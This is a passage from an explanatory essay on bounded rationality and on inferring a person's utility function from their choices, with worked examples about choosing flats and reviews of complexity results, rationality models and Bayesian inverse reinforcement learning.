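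The theorem doesn't apply to systems with finite memory. Without input, such a system either stops or returns to an earlier state and then repeats itself for ever, so an inspector can watch for the repetition. If the system receives input, the inspector can check every combination of state and input. But a memory of *b* bits has 2ᵇ possible states, so 300 bits already allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe, and a brain stores far more than 300 bits. Inspecting a brain exhaustively is therefore possible in principle but hopeless in practice. There may be shortcuts, but a brain's finite memory doesn't guarantee any.

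### Finding the best option

Someone who can evaluate every outcome may still be unable to find the best one. Ana can score the flats on a short list one by one, but she could never finish an endless list. The economist Alain Lewis studied a setting with infinitely many options, where a menu can be any set for which a program can check whether a given option belongs to it. He proved in 1985 that no algorithm can compute a rational agent's choice function in this setting unless that function is trivial.

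Suppose flat 0 is always on Ana's menu, and each flat numbered n, from 1 up, is there if and only if a certain program stops at exactly step n. She prefers every other flat to flat 0. She can check whether flat 500 is available by running the program for 500 steps. But to know whether she should settle for flat 0, she has to know whether the program ever stops. Lewis's result requires endless menus, which people don't face when they look for a flat, but it doesn't rely on any unproved assumption about which problems are hard.

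When menus are finite, the obstacle is computing time. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. They have rarely managed to prove a problem intractable, so most results in this area rest on a conjecture. The best-known one, P ≠ NP, is that for some problems an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time but no algorithm can find one in polynomial time.

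Under standard hardness assumptions, no algorithm can find the best basket of goods within a budget in polynomial time for every utility function and every set of prices. This appears to threaten the economic theory of the consumer, in which people find the best basket whenever they shop. In *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics*, Echenique, Golovin and Wierman (2010) asked whether purchases could ever reveal this difficulty. They proved, without any hardness assumption, that if any utility function explains a set of observed purchases, then so does one that an algorithm can maximise in polynomial time.

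A friend who has Ana's receipts from 40 weeks of shopping, for instance, can't use them to show that Ana is solving a hard problem. The receipts fit many utility functions, and at least one of these always makes shopping easy. In the 2011 version of the paper, the three economists conclude that making rational choices can be easier than solving the optimisation problem that defines them. But the easy function may not be Ana's own, and it may predict different purchases from hers at prices she has not yet faced.

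### When decisions depend on each other

Camara considers a person's whole policy instead of a finite record, and choices between gambles instead of purchases, and reaches a less reassuring result. The person makes many decisions at once. If Ana is furnishing her flat with 20 items and has three options for each, the catalogue lists only 60 options, but she can combine them in about 3.5 billion ways.

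The number of combinations matters only if the decisions affect each other. Camara describes someone who can eat just one piece of fruit before the rest spoils. They choose whether they will receive an apple on heads or on tails, then choose heads or tails for an orange, which depends on the same coin toss. Picking a different side for each fruit guarantees them something to eat, while picking the same side for both leaves a 50 per cent chance of getting nothing. The chance of getting each fruit is 50 per cent whichever side they pick, so someone who makes the two decisions separately has no reason to choose the safe combination. Economists call this habit narrow choice bracketing.

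Camara proves that, if P ≠ NP, narrow bracketing (choosing as if one considered each decision alone) is unavoidable for anyone who meets three conditions. Their choices maximise expected utility, they can make those choices in polynomial time, and they don't care which decision a given payoff comes from, as with income from different investments. Their utility function must then be a sum of separate terms, one for each decision. An investor who meets these conditions and cares only about total income would have to be indifferent to risk.

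The proof turns logic puzzles into gambles. Suppose we want to choose whether *x* and *y* are true or false so that as many as possible of three statements hold: "*x* or *y*", "not *x* or *y*", and "*x* or not *y*". We draw one of the numbers 1, 2 and 3 at random, one for each statement, and let each setting pay a prize when it makes the statement drawn true:

| Choice | Numbers that pay a prize |
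|---|---|
| *x* true | 1 and 3 |
| *x* false | 2 |
| *y* true | 1 and 2 |
| *y* false | 3 |

The person has a use for only one prize. They are certain to win one if *x* and *y* are both true, and have a two in three chance with any other combination. The chance of winning always equals the share of statements that are true, so anyone who could quickly find the best combination in every such menu could quickly solve every puzzle of this kind. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can do that. Camara extends the argument to all utility functions that treat the decisions alike but are not simple sums.

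People bracket narrowly in experiments. Ellis and Freeman (2020), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, gave people sets of related decisions about investing, sharing money with others and shopping. After adjusting for how precisely each model predicts choices, they found that narrow bracketing best described 73 per cent of the participants, while 14 per cent considered all the decisions together. This fits Camara's prediction but doesn't confirm the explanation behind it. The theorem is about how the time needed grows as menus get longer. It doesn't show that any particular menu is hard, because an algorithm could have the best answer to that menu stored. People may bracket narrowly in a small experiment because they don't notice that the decisions are connected.

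### What the refuted hypothesis supported

Unlike sources of income, many decisions are not interchangeable. Someone choosing where to live may also have to decide whether to buy snow boots and how much petrol to use. They can first work out what they would buy in each city and then choose the city. Camara calls this kind of procedure dynamic choice bracketing and proves that it finds the best combination in polynomial time if the decisions do not depend on each other too much.

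To measure entanglement, we link two decisions whenever the value of an option in one depends on what the person picks in the other. The Hadwiger number is the size of the largest group of decisions, all linked to each other, that we can produce by deleting decisions and merging linked ones. The procedure works if this number grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions.

Camara also argued the converse, that if someone maximises expected utility in polynomial time, their decisions can't be more entangled than this. For this, Camara assumed a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, any algorithm that decides whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true, a problem called 3-SAT, needs at least 2 to the power *cn* steps for formulas with *n* variables, where *c* is some fixed number above zero. In Camara's version, this is true even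 if the algorithm receives a short hint that depends only on the length of the problem.

OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another such algorithm. Camara's version of the hypothesis is also false, because an algorithm that receives a hint can ignore it and run Anthropic's algorithm, which uses no hint.

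The converse is therefore no longer supported, although it could still be true. A weaker form in the same paper still holds, assuming that no polynomial-time algorithm solves 3-SAT even with a hint of polynomial length. This conjecture is stronger than P ≠ NP and remains open. If it is true, a person can't maximise expected utility in polynomial time when the Hadwiger number grows as fast as some power of the number of decisions, such as its square root. Polynomial-time maximisation is no longer ruled out for growth rates between a logarithm and such a power.

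The theorem about narrow bracketing needs only P ≠ NP, so the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't affect it. Camara cites a 2018 poll in which 88 per cent of theoretical computer scientists believed that P ≠ NP. One reason given for believing it in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) is that many people have looked for a fast algorithm and failed. Failed searches should persuade us less after the refutation in October 2026, because they had also seemed to support the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

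The claimed refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) will not help anyone choose faster. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

### Good choices that look inconsistent

When a person's decisions are too interdependent for them to find the best combination, they can still use a quick method that gets close to it. For many goals, such methods guarantee a fixed share of the best achievable expected utility, such as a half or two-thirds. But Camara proves that for many of these goals, a person who chooses in polynomial time and guarantees themselves any fixed share of the best result must violate the expected utility axioms. This result also assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve 3-SAT, even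 when given a hint of polynomial length. Bossaerts's *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty* reviews two decades of research on how people deal with such hard problems and reports that they don't follow the prescriptions of rational decision theory.

A sensible shortcut towards a fixed goal can produce inconsistent choices, so inconsistency is not good evidence that Ana has no stable goals. Consistent choices can also mislead her friend. If Ana simplifies a hard problem by ignoring how her decisions affect each other, her choices may fit a utility function perfectly, but that function will describe the simplified problem rather than what she cares about. To recover her goals from her choices, her friend needs to know which shortcuts she takes.

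## Choosing a model of the person's limits

Ana's friend might assume that she makes random slips, that she judges flats on incomplete information, or that she follows a simple rule. Each assumption is a different rationality model. A useful model has to exclude some errors as well as predict others.

### The Boltzmann model

In the Boltzmann model, people choose better options more often but not always. The probability of choosing option *i* is

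P(*i*) = exp(β*u*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β*u*ⱼ)

where *u*ᵢ is the option's utility and the sum runs over every option on the menu. The rationality parameter, β, sets how strongly utility governs choice. Between two options with utilities 2 and 1, a person picks the better one 50 per cent of the time at β = 0, 73 per cent at β = 1 and 95 per cent at β = 3. Economists know the formula as the multinomial logit model. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, call it perhaps the most common model of choice between separate options.

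Choice probabilities depend only on differences in utility, so adding 5 to every utility leaves them unchanged. Doubling every utility and halving β also leaves them unchanged, so β is high or low only relative to the unit of utility. If Ana's attribute weight *c* is 1, the central flat scores 25 and the outer flat 15. At β = 0.1 she takes the central flat 73 per cent of the time. At β = 1 she takes the outer one about once in 22,000 choices.

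The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the formula in 1959 by assuming that the ratio between the probabilities of two options stays the same whatever else is available. If Ana is three times as likely to take the central flat as the outer one, that must still be true when a third flat comes on the market. We can then give the outer flat a weight of 1 and every other flat a weight equal to the ratio of its probability to the outer flat's, so the central flat gets 3. Her probability of choosing a flat from any set is its weight divided by the total weight of the set. If we set the logarithm of each weight equal to β times the flat's utility, we get the Boltzmann formula.

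The economist Daniel McFadden derived the Boltzmann formula from a random utility model, in which Ana judges the utility of each flat with some random error and takes the flat that seems best. If the errors are independent and follow an extreme value distribution, her choices follow the formula exactly. McFadden and the psychologist John Yellott proved in the 1970s that no other error distribution gives this result. Matějka and McKay point out that nobody has a clear economic or psychological reason to expect this distribution.

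The model predicts that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, and that someone facing the same menu twice may choose differently. It can't make a worse option more popular than a better one, so it can't represent systematic errors. Adding a new option also can't make an existing one more popular in the model. The third flat from earlier, with 55 square metres and a 50-minute commute, is worse than the outer flat in both respects. At β = 0.1, adding it lowers the outer flat's chance of being chosen from 27 to 24 per cent, whereas people in experiments tend to move towards the option that the addition resembles. The model also gives the third flat a 9 per cent chance, which seems too high for anyone who can read the two advertisements side by side.

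Near-duplicates cause a related problem, which the economist Gérard Debreu raised in 1960. Suppose a traveller takes the bus half the time and the train half the time, and then a second bus is added that is identical except for its colour. Luce's assumption requires the train and the old bus to remain equally likely, and the new bus is as good as the old one, so the model predicts that the traveller will take each of the three a third of the time. More plausibly, the traveller would still take the train half the time and split the other half between the buses. Someone using the Boltzmann model to predict which flats people rent would similarly overstate the popularity of a building with many identical flats.

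A low β doesn't always mean that a person is bad at pursuing their goals. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that people who have to choose between options they can't compare will seem to have limited rationality, because they may pick at random and later reverse their choice. If Simon was right that people have no weights for adding salary and climate together, then some of what the Boltzmann model treats as error occurs because people have no preference between the options.

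### Costly information

In his theory of rational inattention, the economist Christopher Sims identified another source of error. People could often find out everything relevant to a choice, but attention takes effort, so they learn only what is worth that effort. Sims measured uncertainty by entropy, which for *M* equally likely possibilities is the logarithm of *M*. The effort of getting information is then proportional to how much the information reduces entropy on average, or roughly to the number of yes-or-no questions someone would need to ask.

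Matějka and McKay applied this to choices from a menu and found the Boltzmann formula again, without assuming any special distribution of errors. Their decision maker may ask about anything, in any detail, at a price of λ per unit of information. The derivation goes as follows:

1. Let P*ᵢ* be Ana's chance of taking option *i* given how things really are, and *q*ᵢ her average chance of taking it over all the situations she thought possible before she investigated.
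2. The information she needs costs λ times the average of Σ P*ᵢ* log(P*ᵢ*/*q*ᵢ). This is zero if she chooses the same way whatever the facts are.
3. Under her best strategy, *u*ᵢ − λ log(P*ᵢ*/*q*ᵢ) is the same for every option she might take. If one option had a higher figure, she would gain by taking it slightly more often.
4. It follows that P*ᵢ* = *q*ᵢ exp(*u*ᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ *q*ⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ/λ).

If Ana can't tell the options apart beforehand, every *q*ᵢ is the same and cancels out. This leaves the Boltzmann model with β = 1/λ, so a low β means that information takes a lot of effort to acquire.

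Otherwise her first impressions matter. Suppose they favour the central flat by 0.8 to 0.2, but the outer flat is better, with a utility of 2 against 1. If λ is 1, she still takes the central flat about 60 per cent of the time. The plain Boltzmann model can't produce this error, in which someone usually picks the worse option because it looked better at the start.

Rational inattention also avoids Debreu's problem. If the traveller knows that the two buses are equally good, he gains nothing by telling them apart, and he still takes the train half the time. Matějka and McKay also consider buses that are usually but not always alike, and show that the more alike two options are, the less often people choose either of them.

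Adding an option can make an existing one more likely to be chosen. Suppose the outer flat is worth 1 to Ana if the railway line stays open and 0 if it closes, while the central flat is worth a half either way. She is so confident that the line will close that she takes the central flat without checking. Then a flat beside the tracks becomes available, worth far more than the other two if the line closes and far less if it stays open. Ana now has enough reason to check, and if she learns that the line will stay open, she takes the outer flat. The trackside flat has raised the probability that she chooses the outer flat from zero, which is impossible in any random utility model.

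The theory still can't explain why a plainly inferior flat draws people towards the one it resembles. In the theory, someone who knows beforehand that an option is worse in every situation will never take it, and its presence won't change their other choices. The theory also can't represent someone who consistently misjudges the odds, because it assumes people draw the correct conclusions from whatever they learn. Its predictions about stakes depend on how it limits attention. If each unit of information takes Ana the same effort to get, doubling the importance of every difference between flats makes her investigate more and err less. If she instead has a fixed amount of attention, as in one of Sims's versions, doubling the stakes changes nothing.

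Researchers have begun to apply the theory to consumer data. Goethe University Frankfurt's *New article in Quantitative Marketing and Economics* describes a model by Sergey Turlo and colleagues that is meant to explain why shoppers ignore important product features, which random utility models struggle to do.

### The best procedure a person can run

In rational inattention, gathering information lowers a person's payoff but thinking does not. Ana loses nothing by working out the ideal set of questions, however difficult that is. Bounded optimality also accounts for the time and computation that thinking takes. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian developed it for computer programs in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). A program is bounded-optimal for a machine if no other program that the machine could run would do better on it. Unlike perfect rationality, this standard is always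 attainable, because it compares a program only with others that the same machine could run.

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the same idea to people. Of all the procedures a person's brain can execute, the resource-rational one has the highest value of

expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and mental effort used

To model someone this way, a researcher specifies the problem they face, the mental operations available to them and the time or effort each one takes. The researcher then derives the best procedure, compares its predictions with what people do, and revises the assumptions if the two don't match.

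Simon's satisficing can be the best procedure. Suppose flats score anywhere from 0 to 100 for Ana, with every score equally likely, and each viewing takes time and effort that she values at 3 points. If she decides in advance to view five flats and take the best, she can expect a score of 83.3, or 68.3 after subtracting 15 points for the viewings. No other fixed number does better. But if she sets an aspiration level of 75.5 and takes the first flat that reaches it, she can expect 75.5 after subtracting the points for her viewings. If she had already found a flat scoring 75.5, one more viewing would improve her best score by 3 points on average, just enough to offset the time and effort. If she valued the time and effort of each viewing at 10 points, her best aspiration level would be about 55.

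Ana doesn't have to do this calculation. If she did, she would also have to decide how much effort to spend on it, then how much effort to spend on that decision, and so on. Thorstad (2022) describes this regress in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*. Lieder and Griffiths avoid it by leaving most of the optimising to evolution, childhood development and experience. People inherit or learn procedures that work well on average in the situations they are used to, but they may still think too long about one choice and too little about another.

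Some biases can also be explained as ways of saving effort. Griffiths (2019), in *Humans*, considers people who judge a risky action by imagining a few of its possible outcomes. If they imagined each outcome as often as it occurs, they would usually miss the rare disasters. In Russian roulette, with one bullet in six chambers, they would need to imagine 38 rounds to be 99.9 per cent sure of picturing the bullet at least once. With only a few tries, it is more reliable to imagine outcomes in proportion to their probability multiplied by the size of their utility, whether good or bad. This makes people overestimate the chance of shark attacks and plane crashes. They err in a predictable direction, which the Boltzmann model can't reproduce.

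A resource-rational person can't persist with a procedure when they could have learned another that gives better results for less effort, but real people may. Lieder and Griffiths cite experiments in which people earn points for correctly judging whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right. People wait for more evidence than they should if they want to earn points as fast as possible. Lieder and Griffiths treat resource rationality as a way of generating hypotheses about the mind, and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

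### Short horizons and simple rules

Some models specify the shortcut directly, without deriving it from the effort of thinking. In a model with limited planning depth, a person adds up the value of each action's consequences over the next *d* steps and ignores later ones. Suppose Ana's reward function, which gives her utility at each step, assigns one flat 5 a year for two years and then, when the rent goes up, 1 a year. It assigns another flat 3 every year. Over five years the second flat is better, by 15 to 13, but if Ana looks only two years ahead, she sees 10 against 6 and takes the first.

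This model predicts that people will neglect distant consequences, however large. On its own, it can't produce mistakes about anything within the horizon. Griffiths adds that a short horizon can make optimism useful. Someone planning a twenty-year career who can see only about five years ahead does better if they overestimate the chance of good events.

Another shortcut is to decide on one attribute. Under the rule psychologists call take-the-best, Ana compares two flats on the attribute that matters most to her and looks at the next one only if they tie. If size comes first, she takes 41 square metres with a 90-minute commute over 40 square metres with a 15-minute one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that rules of this kind allow no trade-offs, so no saving in travel time can make up for the lost square metre. These rules don't use an attribute weight like *c*, so Ana's choices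 would reveal the order of her attributes but not how much a minute of travel is worth to her.

Take-the-best can't produce random variation or, if Ana notices every difference in size, choices that go in circles. But suppose she treats sizes within 5 square metres of each other as equal:

| Flat | Size | Commute |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 m² | 10 minutes |
| B | 44 m² | 20 minutes |
| C | 48 m² | 30 minutes |

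She chooses A over B and B over C for the shorter commute, but C over A because C is clearly larger. Her choices are circular even though she always prefers more space and less travel.

Satisficing leads to different mistakes. Thorstad imagines someone booking a hotel room for a conference who wants one that is under $150, within five miles, and rated at least three stars, with breakfast included. She might reject an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, then book a barely acceptable one near her price limit. She treats $149 as no worse than $1 and ignores features not on her list. Her choice also depends on the order in which she sees the rooms, whereas someone who compared every room on one attribute would choose the same one in any order. But a satisficer can't knowingly take a room that fails one of her requirements when an earlier room met them all.

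Thorstad cites research in which simple rules reliably beat more complicated ones in some settings. We would need experiments to find out how often people choose flats by such rules.

### Decision field theory and Sotala's argument

In decision field theory, which the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993, Ana's attention moves from one consequence to another, and each one pushes her towards one option or the other until her preference is strong enough to act on. In a simple version, each thought changes her preference as follows:

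new preference = *s* × old preference + difference in payoff on the consequence she is thinking about

If *s* is less than 1, earlier thoughts fade. She decides when her preference reaches a threshold in either direction.

Suppose *c* is 1 again, *s* is 1, and Ana is equally likely to think about travel or space at each moment. A thought about travel moves her 30 points towards the central flat, and a thought about space moves her 20 points towards the outer one. With a threshold of 20, her first thought decides, so she takes the better flat half the time. With a threshold of 60, she takes it 73 per cent of the time. If she starts out leaning 20 points towards the outer flat, this falls to 57 per cent.

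The theory therefore predicts that people make more mistakes when they hurry, and that a good enough alternative can overcome an initial leaning if they have time. Consequences can also matter more as commitment approaches, and research suggests that this effect is steeper for losses than for gains. Ana could be keen on a flat for weeks and back out on the day she is due to sign. Under the simple version above, she can't choose an option that is worse on every consequence she considers, because each thought moves her towards the other option.

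If she starts neutral, forgets nothing, and changes her preference only a little with each thought, the theory gives almost the same choice probabilities as the Boltzmann model, with β proportional to the threshold. The theory's extra detail may add little when the only data are choices made under similar conditions. It is more useful when the data also include how long each decision took.

Kaj Sotala, a contributor to LessWrong, used decision field theory to argue that utility functions mislead us when we apply them to people. Sotala granted that a utility function could represent anyone's preferences, but so could many other kinds of model, and Sotala asked which are useful and which encourage false intuitions. Utility functions suit an artificial agent that we want to be predictable, with stable preferences that nobody can exploit. But people's choices depend on what they happen to notice,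 how long they have to decide, and how close they are to committing themselves, and a utility function draws attention away from these influences.

The obvious reply is that decision field theory contains a utility function. Sotala presented the theory in seven stages, starting with ordinary expected utility theory, with payoffs such as 200 and −500. The later stages add features such as wandering attention, a threshold and an initial leaning, but the payoffs stay the same. One commenter welcomed this as a neat division between what people want and the noise and shifts of attention that affect their choices. In the terms used here, the payoffs are the utility function and the rest is a rationality model. Sotala anticipated part of this reply and accepted that the later stages might only reflect a lack of computing power.

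This reply answers the claim that people are too changeable for a utility function, but it doesn't show that the payoffs are fixed. Sotala thought it plainly false that people always value an outcome the same way once they reach it. The same commenter noted that in prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of risky choice, people value changes from a starting point that can move. Ana may be delighted with 40 square metres if she comes from a single room and disappointed if she comes from a house. Attention can't explain that difference. A modeller would have to include her previous home in the outcome or treat the effect of the comparison as an error.

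### What would count against a resource-rational account

A modeller can explain any flat Ana takes by assuming that searching was hard for her if the flat is poor and easy if it is good. In a 2020 commentary on resource-rational analysis, the cognitive scientists Bates, Sims and Jacobs objected that it "fails to constrain what counts as a constraint". The danger is the same as with utility functions over histories, except that the modeller adjusts the person's limits instead of the outcomes.

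In *A Topological Learning Theoretic Justification for Bounded Rational Analysis*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) accepts that we can't disprove the general claim that people do the best they can within their limits. It is true of everyone if we count anything in a person's mind that harms their performance as a limit. But we can test which limits a person has, and Fleig-Goldstein recommends starting by assuming as few as possible. Suppose Ana has no trouble remembering flats. Her choices will still be compatible with a memory limit that hasn't affected them yet, so a modeller who starts by assuming one may never discover the mistake. If the modeller starts by assuming no memory limit, a single lapse can prove that assumption wrong.

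This advice doesn't help researchers choose between different limits, such as poor memory and slow calculation, that explain the same lapse. The argument for it also assumes that they can always run another test from the same starting point. They can't do that with Ana, because she learns from every viewing, but they can do it with new participants. The method is therefore better at finding limits that people share than at finding Ana's.

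To choose between models of a person's limits, we need evidence about costs that is independent of the choice we are trying to explain. Ana's friend could find out how much she would pay someone to view a flat for her, and use that as the cost of a viewing. If video tours then cut the cost from 3 points to 1, her aspiration level should rise from 75.5 to about 86. If she still accepts flats that score 76, either the cost or the whole account is wrong, and the friend can't fix this by choosing a new cost afterwards to match what she did.

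In a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's article, Bejjanki and Aslin note that in many studies, children under about 8 to 12 combine different sources of information poorly. The children may lack the ability to combine them, or the tasks may demand too much of their memory and attention. When Bejjanki, Aslin and a colleague simplified the task, children of 6 and 7 combined what they saw with what they had learned as well as adults did, which supports the second explanation.

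Lieder and Griffiths reply to Bates, Sims and Jacobs that researchers must base the limits they assume on evidence or test them. But they agree that identifying limits is a bottleneck, since poor performance can come from a bad procedure, scarce resources or both. They suggest that assuming people use their resources well can help separate the two. The assumption helps only by ruling out bad procedures in advance, so the resulting estimate of someone's limits can't be evidence that they use their resources well.

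Modellers can also adjust their assumptions about the environment. When the critics Davis and Marcus pointed to everyday failures of memory, Lieder and Griffiths suggested that human memory may suit the conditions in which it evolved better than today's. That may be true, but it needs its own evidence. Griffiths also concedes that some bad choices have nothing to do with limited thinking. When asked about people who eat too much sugar and fat although they know it is bad for them, he said he did not claim to explain all such behaviour.

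Which model Ana's friend should use depends on what else the friend knows. If the friend has only a list of Ana's choices between distinct flats, the Boltzmann model is a reasonable start. Records of what she looked up or how long she took would justify a more detailed model. The friend can also combine models, for example by adding random slips to a short planning horizon. The wrong model can lead the friend to infer the wrong goals for Ana.

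| Model | How the person chooses | Errors it predicts | Errors it can't produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | At random, favouring higher utility | Frequent small mistakes, rare large ones | Usually preferring the worse option |
| Rational inattention | After learning what is worth the cost | Relying too much on first impressions | Taking an option known to be worse in every situation |
| Resource rationality | By the best procedure they can run | Cutting corners when thought is costly | Keeping a procedure that is both worse and more effortful than one they could have learned |
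| Limited planning depth | By adding up the next *d* steps | Neglecting later consequences | Mistakes within the horizon |
| Take-the-best | On the most important attribute that differs | Refusing good trade-offs | Random variation |
| Satisficing | By taking the first acceptable option | Missing better options further on | Passing over an acceptable option for an unacceptable one |
| Decision field theory (simple version) | When accumulated preference reaches a threshold | More mistakes under time pressure | Taking an option that is worse on every consequence considered |

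## Estimating the utility function from choices

For any utility function Ana's friend might propose, a rationality model gives the probability of each choice she could make. The friend wants to reason in the other direction, from her choices to her utility function. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes this possible. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), used it to infer what an expert values from the expert's behaviour. The method has four steps:

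1. List the candidate utility functions.
2. Give each candidate a prior probability, which states how plausible it is before any choices come in.
3. Use the rationality model to calculate how probable each candidate makes the choices that the person actually made. This number is the candidate's likelihood.
4. Multiply each prior by its likelihood, then divide the results by their total so that they add up to 1. These are the posterior probabilities.

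### Ana's four choices

Suppose Ana chooses four times between a flat of type A, with a short commute, and a flat of type B, with more space. For simplicity, type A scores 1 for commute and 0 for space, type B scores the reverse, and the weights Ana gives to commute and space add up to 1. Her friend considers only two candidate pairs of weights. In the first, commute has weight 0.8 and space 0.2, so type A is better by 0.6. In the second, the weights are reversed and type B is better by 0.6.

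Ana takes type A three times and type B once. Her friend starts by giving each candidate a probability of 50 per cent and uses the Boltzmann model. If commute weighs 0.8 and β is 2, the chance that she takes type A is 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × 0.6)), or 0.769. The table gives the remaining steps for β = 2 and β = 0.5:

| Step | β = 2 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of taking type A if commute weighs 0.8 | 0.769 | 0.574 |
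| Chance of taking type A if commute weighs 0.2 | 0.231 | 0.426 |
| Likelihood if commute weighs 0.8 | 0.769³ × 0.231 = 0.105 | 0.574³ × 0.426 = 0.081 |
| Likelihood if commute weighs 0.2 | 0.231³ × 0.769 = 0.0095 | 0.426³ × 0.574 = 0.044 |
| Posterior probability that commute weighs 0.8 | 0.105 / (0.105 + 0.0095) = 92% | 0.081 / (0.081 + 0.044) = 65% |

The priors are equal, so they cancel in the last row.

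The two columns use the same choices, but the friend learns much more from them at β = 2. Ana seldom takes the worse type at that value, so she would be unlikely to choose type A three times out of four if she didn't care about her commute. At β = 0.5 she takes the worse type 43 per cent of the time, so the same choices could easily be luck. Each choice of type A multiplies the odds in favour of the first candidate by exp(0.6β), and each choice of type B divides them by the same factor. At β = 0.5, Ana would have to choose type A eight more times than type B before her friend could be 92 per cent sure.

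The value of β can reverse the conclusion. If the friend knows that only a quarter of renters put commute first, and uses that as the prior, the posterior probability that the weight on commute is 0.8 is 79 per cent at β = 2 but 38 per cent at β = 0.5.

A friend who doesn't know β can estimate it too, by listing combinations of a weight and a β. If the four combinations in the table start out equally likely, Ana's four choices raise the probability that commute weighs 0.8 to 78 per cent, but only move the probability that β is 2 from 50 to 48 per cent. The choices are therefore some evidence about her weights, but almost none about how reliably she acts on them.

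More choices of the same kind may not help. If the friend also allows other weights, a commute weight of 0.65 with β = 4 gives the same 0.769 chance of taking type A as a weight of 0.8 with β = 2, so the friend cannot distinguish the two from any number of choices between types A and B. The friend could instead look at choices between two flats of the same size, only one of which has a short commute. Ana would take the flat with the short commute 93 per cent of the time in the first case and 83 per cent in the second. In machine learning, the method in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) can plan such tests by choosing whichever starting situation for the next demonstration will reduce uncertainty the most.

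These calculations assume that Ana's weights stay the same, which is false if she is still learning what she likes. They also rank only the candidates on the list, so they can't show that Ana cares about something the list leaves out, such as morning light.

### A search through 526 utility functions

In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) studied how people value what others get. Participants chose between two ways of allocating points, such as 5 for themselves and 2 for a partner, or 3 each. Someone who takes 3 each may want the partner to have more, or may dislike being ahead. Researchers can't separate these motives if they always offer the same kind of choice, so Stanley and colleagues drew each of the four payoffs at random from 1 to 5, which gives 625 possible pairs of options.

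One study built 526 candidate utility functions by switching 17 features on and off, such as whether being behind counts differently from being ahead. It fitted each function to data from 73 undergraduates, who played online in groups of four to eight. Each student gave about 120 responses, sometimes choosing and sometimes predicting a partner's choice, with eight seconds for each response.

The search rewarded functions for fitting the responses and penalised them for each adjustable parameter. The function with the best score has four weights and three exponents:

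utility = *s* × (own gain)^*p* + *o* × (partner's gain)^*q* − *e* × (points behind)^*r* − *g* × (points ahead)^*r*

The gains are differences from the other option on the menu. Six standard functions from earlier research did much worse, and the best of them ranked 255th.

The winning function is probably more complicated than the data justify. Stanley and colleagues fitted seven parameters for each of 73 students, 511 in total, but applied the penalty as if all the students shared one set of seven. If the penalty counted all 511, the fits in the paper would favour a function with only two or three parameters. The researchers checked with simulated players that their search finds the seven-parameter function when that function produced the data. But these simulations concentrated on the winning function, so they provide little evidence about whether the search would wrongly choose it when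 the true function is simpler.

Other simulations tested how well the method recovers one person's parameters. The correlation between true and estimated values was 0.83 for the weight on one's own payoff and 0.86 for the weight on the partner's, but below 0.4 for two of the exponents. The method therefore recovers what a student cares about much better than the exact shape of their utility function. One function also may not suit everyone. When the researchers allowed two functions, the one that measures gains and losses from the middle payoff of 3 was a better fit for 37 of the 73 students.

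On average, the students gave their own payoff a weight of 0.68 and their partner's a weight of 0.05. They minded being ahead (0.26) more than being behind (0.02), the reverse of what most earlier studies found. A third of them gave their partner's payoff a negative weight. Some of this may be strategic, since they knew they might meet the same partner again. The paper reports that a typical person values their own payoff about nine times as much as a stranger's. That figure is an average of ratios for just 30 students, so a few who put almost no weight on their partner's payoff can raise it a lot. On average, these students gave themselves 75.5 per cent of the combined weight, a ratio of about three to one.

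### How people infer each other's values

People also have to infer what others want from the choices they make. In the Utility Bayesian Model, observers follow the same four steps as Ana's friend. An observer starts with a probability distribution over another person's possible weights and revises it after seeing each choice.

To test this, Stanley and colleagues had 83 people watch four computer players and make 160 predictions each about their choices. One player maximised the total payoff, one maximised its own, one tried to come out ahead and one reduced its own payoff. The model had an error score of 5,811, compared with 13,272 for random guessing. A version that never learned from the choices scored 10,684, and one that used only the latest choice scored 12,058.

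The researchers also tried more than 15,000 models in which observers sort others into a few types, such as selfish and competitive. The best scored about 8,470. A model given the game's four types and their frequencies from the start did worse than random guessing, because the participants didn't have that information. These results are good evidence that the participants combined old beliefs with new evidence and thought of motives as matters of degree, at least in this game. They don't show that the participants multiplied probabilities in their heads, and Stanley and colleagues say simpler procedures might produce similar predictions.

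The 73 students who made predictions about real partners overestimated their partners' generosity, expecting an average weight of 0.15 on the other person's payoff. They also expected people to mind being behind more than being ahead. The students' own weights didn't predict what they expected of others, so the study found no sign that they assumed their partners were like themselves.

### Choices over time

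Ana's four choices were separate, but many decisions affect what someone can do later. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) studies Harold Zurcher, who managed maintenance at a bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. According to Iskhakov's notes on the model, each bus came in once a month, and Zurcher either gave it ordinary maintenance or replaced its engine. A new engine costs more that month but saves money later. A modeller who looked only at the immediate cost would have to conclude that Zurcher liked spending money or made a mistake when he replaced an engine.

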